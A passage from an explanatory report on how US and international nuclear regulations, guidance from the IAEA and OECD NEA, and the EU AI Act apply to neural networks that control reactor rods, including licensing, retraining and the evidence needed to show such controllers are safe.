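For a neural network that controls the rods, the gaps in testing and operator training matter most. If a guide dropped the rod controls from training, operators would be less able to take over when the network fails.

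The regulations themselves have fewer conflicts with AI. Most require an action without specifying that a person must perform it, and most leave the method of calculation open. The exceptions are calculations of emergency core cooling and of how well metal resists cracking, which must use models based on physics. A neural network could not simply replace those models, however accurate it was. This has little effect on a controller, which would not normally do either calculation.

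The institute suggested writing new guides on problems common to many uses of AI instead of amending all 71. An NRC working group then considered nine options. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, lists five that the group preferred, including a universal guide to AI and a handbook for NRC staff. The four least preferred were new regulations, no change, revising the guides one by one, and relying on AI standards from professional bodies. Dennis also acknowledges that without guidance, neither an applicant nor the NRC can easily tell whether an application is complete.

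The NRC is also running a trial evaluation of a machine-learning system that monitors the condition of equipment. The report on the trial was still a draft in March 2026, according to the agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. The trial should show what evidence the NRC finds convincing, but monitoring is an easier case than control because a wrong output does not directly move any equipment.

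### Advice from the IAEA and the OECD

*Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a September 2025 report from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), calls regulatory requirements for AI "nascent". The IAEA sets international nuclear safety standards, but the report's recommendations are experts' opinions and do not represent a consensus of member states.

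The advice on reactor control isn't entirely consistent. One recommendation is to place strict limits on AI that controls reactors, to prevent decisions that could lead to a meltdown. Another is to isolate AI from safety-critical systems "such as reactor control", but nobody can isolate a controller from the system it controls. The two recommendations are compatible only if the isolation applies to the equipment that protects the reactor, which engineers already keep separate from the control system.

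The IAEA suggests giving AI more authority in stages. At first, the software only makes recommendations while people run the plant as before. If it performs well, it acts under supervision, and later it may act alone. The organization running the plant should decide in advance what performance each stage requires.

This is sensible, but success at one stage is limited evidence that the software will succeed at the next. While the software only recommends, it never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. El-Genk and Schriener's imitation networks performed worse when they had to do so. Operators also reject some bad recommendations, so a good record at the supervised stage may be partly due to their judgment.

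According to the report, if a learned controller that matters to safety starts using a sensor that was not previously needed for safety, a faulty reading can have much worse effects than before. The plant may then have to put the sensor in a higher safety class, so giving a network every available measurement may create a lot of work for engineers.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency brought together regulators, plant licensees and technology specialists to examine a mock safety case, which also covered security, safeguards against the misuse of nuclear material, and environmental protection. The imaginary AI system looked for anomalies in live plant data but did not control the plant. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants saw considerable value in such a system but found it hard to justify technically. They proposed an expert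 group to write guidance on subjects such as validation and the conditions under which AI may operate.

The discussion most relevant to control was about using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits. If a plant narrows its margins because the software will supposedly detect trouble early, a missed anomaly could do as much harm as a bad command. Participants wanted several independent barriers, such as checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physical model. They concluded that explainability is not enough where failure would have serious consequences. The IAEA, by comparison, says that explainability usually takes priority over accuracy in safety-critical uses. Explaining a wrong command may help investigators afterwards, but it doesn't prevent the command from being carried out.

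### What has changed since mid-2026

In May 2025, an executive order directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. Several proposals could affect learned controllers, but no publicly reported proposal sets specific requirements for them. Public reports also show no NRC decision to approve or refuse a learned controller for a power reactor.

The most relevant proposal is Part 57, a set of rules for microreactors and other reactors of similar risk. According to the NRC, it would let applicants design reactors to run remotely or without operators, and use industry-approved quality-assurance programmes instead of meeting the NRC's existing requirements. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* reports that the NRC asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation by 15 June. The Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for nuclear power, thinks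 the rule's success will depend partly on its assumptions about autonomous operation. If the NRC relaxes both staffing and quality-assurance requirements, it will have to rely more on evidence about the controller itself.

On 1 July, the NRC proposed a much broader, 553-page rewrite covering how plants get their licences and modify their equipment. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency hopes to finalise it around the end of the year or early in 2027, so some of today's rules may not last long.

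The NRC has finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from demonstration reactors that the Departments of Energy and Defense build. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes the agency as saying it will still carry out independent reviews. A developer could test a learned controller on a demonstration reactor and submit the results, but would have to show that results from that reactor and that version of the network also apply to a commercial plant.

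At an NRC workshop on 15 September, the agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said NRC staff need to understand what an AI system does, what evidence supports it and how it could fail. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that the agency is still working out where its approach to AI in plants may need to change.

### Does the EU AI Act cover reactor controllers?

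The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, though it does not single out nuclear plants. The requirements for such systems, which are now due to apply from December 2027, include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

It is unclear whether a reactor controller counts as a safety component. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines the term to include any component whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover a rod controller. But an explanatory passage describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but that it doesn't need to function. An AI safety filter fits this description, but a controller the plant needs to run does not. The Act's duties therefore probably apply to AI in a protective role, and may apply to controllers whose failure could hurt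 someone.

The Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research, so an experiment like the one at PUR-1 would probably fall outside it. For AI in electricity supply, developers check their own compliance without an outside assessor. A nuclear regulator's review would usually be more demanding, so the Act is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using a learned controller in Europe.

### Are the present rules flexible enough?

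Officials at the NRC mostly think its existing regulations can accommodate AI. Matt Dennis, the data scientist who reported on the working group, said in February 2025 that the regulations are "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence". Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) also quotes his caveat that verifying qualities such as explainability is more complicated. The NRC now describes its framework as "generally sufficient to accommodate SI". SI stands for "super intelligence", which the agency has started to use in place of "AI" under an executive order of 29 September 2026. Both terms refer to the same technology, according to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page.

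The opposing view is that the rules assume equipment whose behaviour engineers can fully specify. Much of the evidence for this comes from the nuclear regulators CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, which acknowledge that existing standards and guidance "were not written with AI technologies in mind" and that the usual software checks may not find all the errors in an AI system. They also note that reactor operators can memorise a logic circuit and notice when it malfunctions, which nobody can do with a large neural network.

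Dennis was a principal author of that paper, so the two views are closer than they first appear. Regulations mostly state what a plant must achieve, while standards and guides describe how to demonstrate it. AI fits badly with the standards and guides.

To test both views, suppose the owner of an existing US plant wants to replace its rod controller with a neural network and retrain the network at each refuelling, about every 18 months. Whether the owner needs the NRC's approval depends on a regulation known as 50.59, which lets plants change their equipment without approval unless the change meets one of eight criteria. One is that the change could cause a type of accident that the plant's safety analysis doesn't cover. Another is that it would increase the frequency of an accident by more than a minimal amount.

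The first of these criteria supports the view that the rules are flexible. If the network can command only the same rods, at the same maximum speed and in the same groups, its worst failure is probably a rod withdrawal that the plant has already analysed. The owner can show this without explaining how the network works. But if the network also controls boron, its worst failure may not have been analysed, because safety analyses usually treat a rod withdrawal and an accidental dilution of boron as separate events, and one network could cause both at once. The owner would then have to analyse the combinations or install limits that prevent them.

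The criterion on accident frequency supports the opposing view. Engineers can list the ways a conventional controller fails, such as a broken circuit card or a wrong constant, and estimate the rates from plant records. They have no such list or records for a new network. Suppose the safety analysis expects the controller to cause a rod withdrawal once in 100 years (an illustrative figure). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the network is no worse, the owner would need about 300 reactor-years without such a withdrawal. Running one version for 18 months at one plant provides only 1.5 reactor-years.

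For many digital replacements, NRC guidance from 2018 lets engineers avoid this problem by arguing, without giving a number, that a failure is unlikely. They can base the argument on the equipment's design, the quality of the process that produced it and its operating history. A new neural network has no operating history, and the NRC has not yet said what counts as a good training process. Guidance on this would help an applicant more than a new regulation, which supports the working group's preference.

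Retraining the network every 18 months raises the question each time of whether it needs a new approval. The IAEA says that retraining should not affect the basis of a plant's licence unless it significantly changes what the software does or its effect on safety. It is difficult to show that retraining has not made such a change. The NRC could perhaps approve the retraining procedure and its acceptance tests once, so that the owner would need a new approval only if a retrained network failed the tests.

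Supporters of the present rules can also point out that regulators already license human operators, whose behaviour nobody can specify either. Regulators rely on training, examinations and monitoring, and participants in the OECD exercise suggested using the industry's knowledge of human decisions to set expectations for AI. The comparison has limits. Researchers have spent decades studying how people fail, and examiners can assume that someone who handles a pump failure correctly also understands related problems, whereas a network that passes the same examination may have learned only the cases in it. If every plant in a fleet runs the same network, an examiner would also have to judge the whole fleet's risk, not just one controller's competence.
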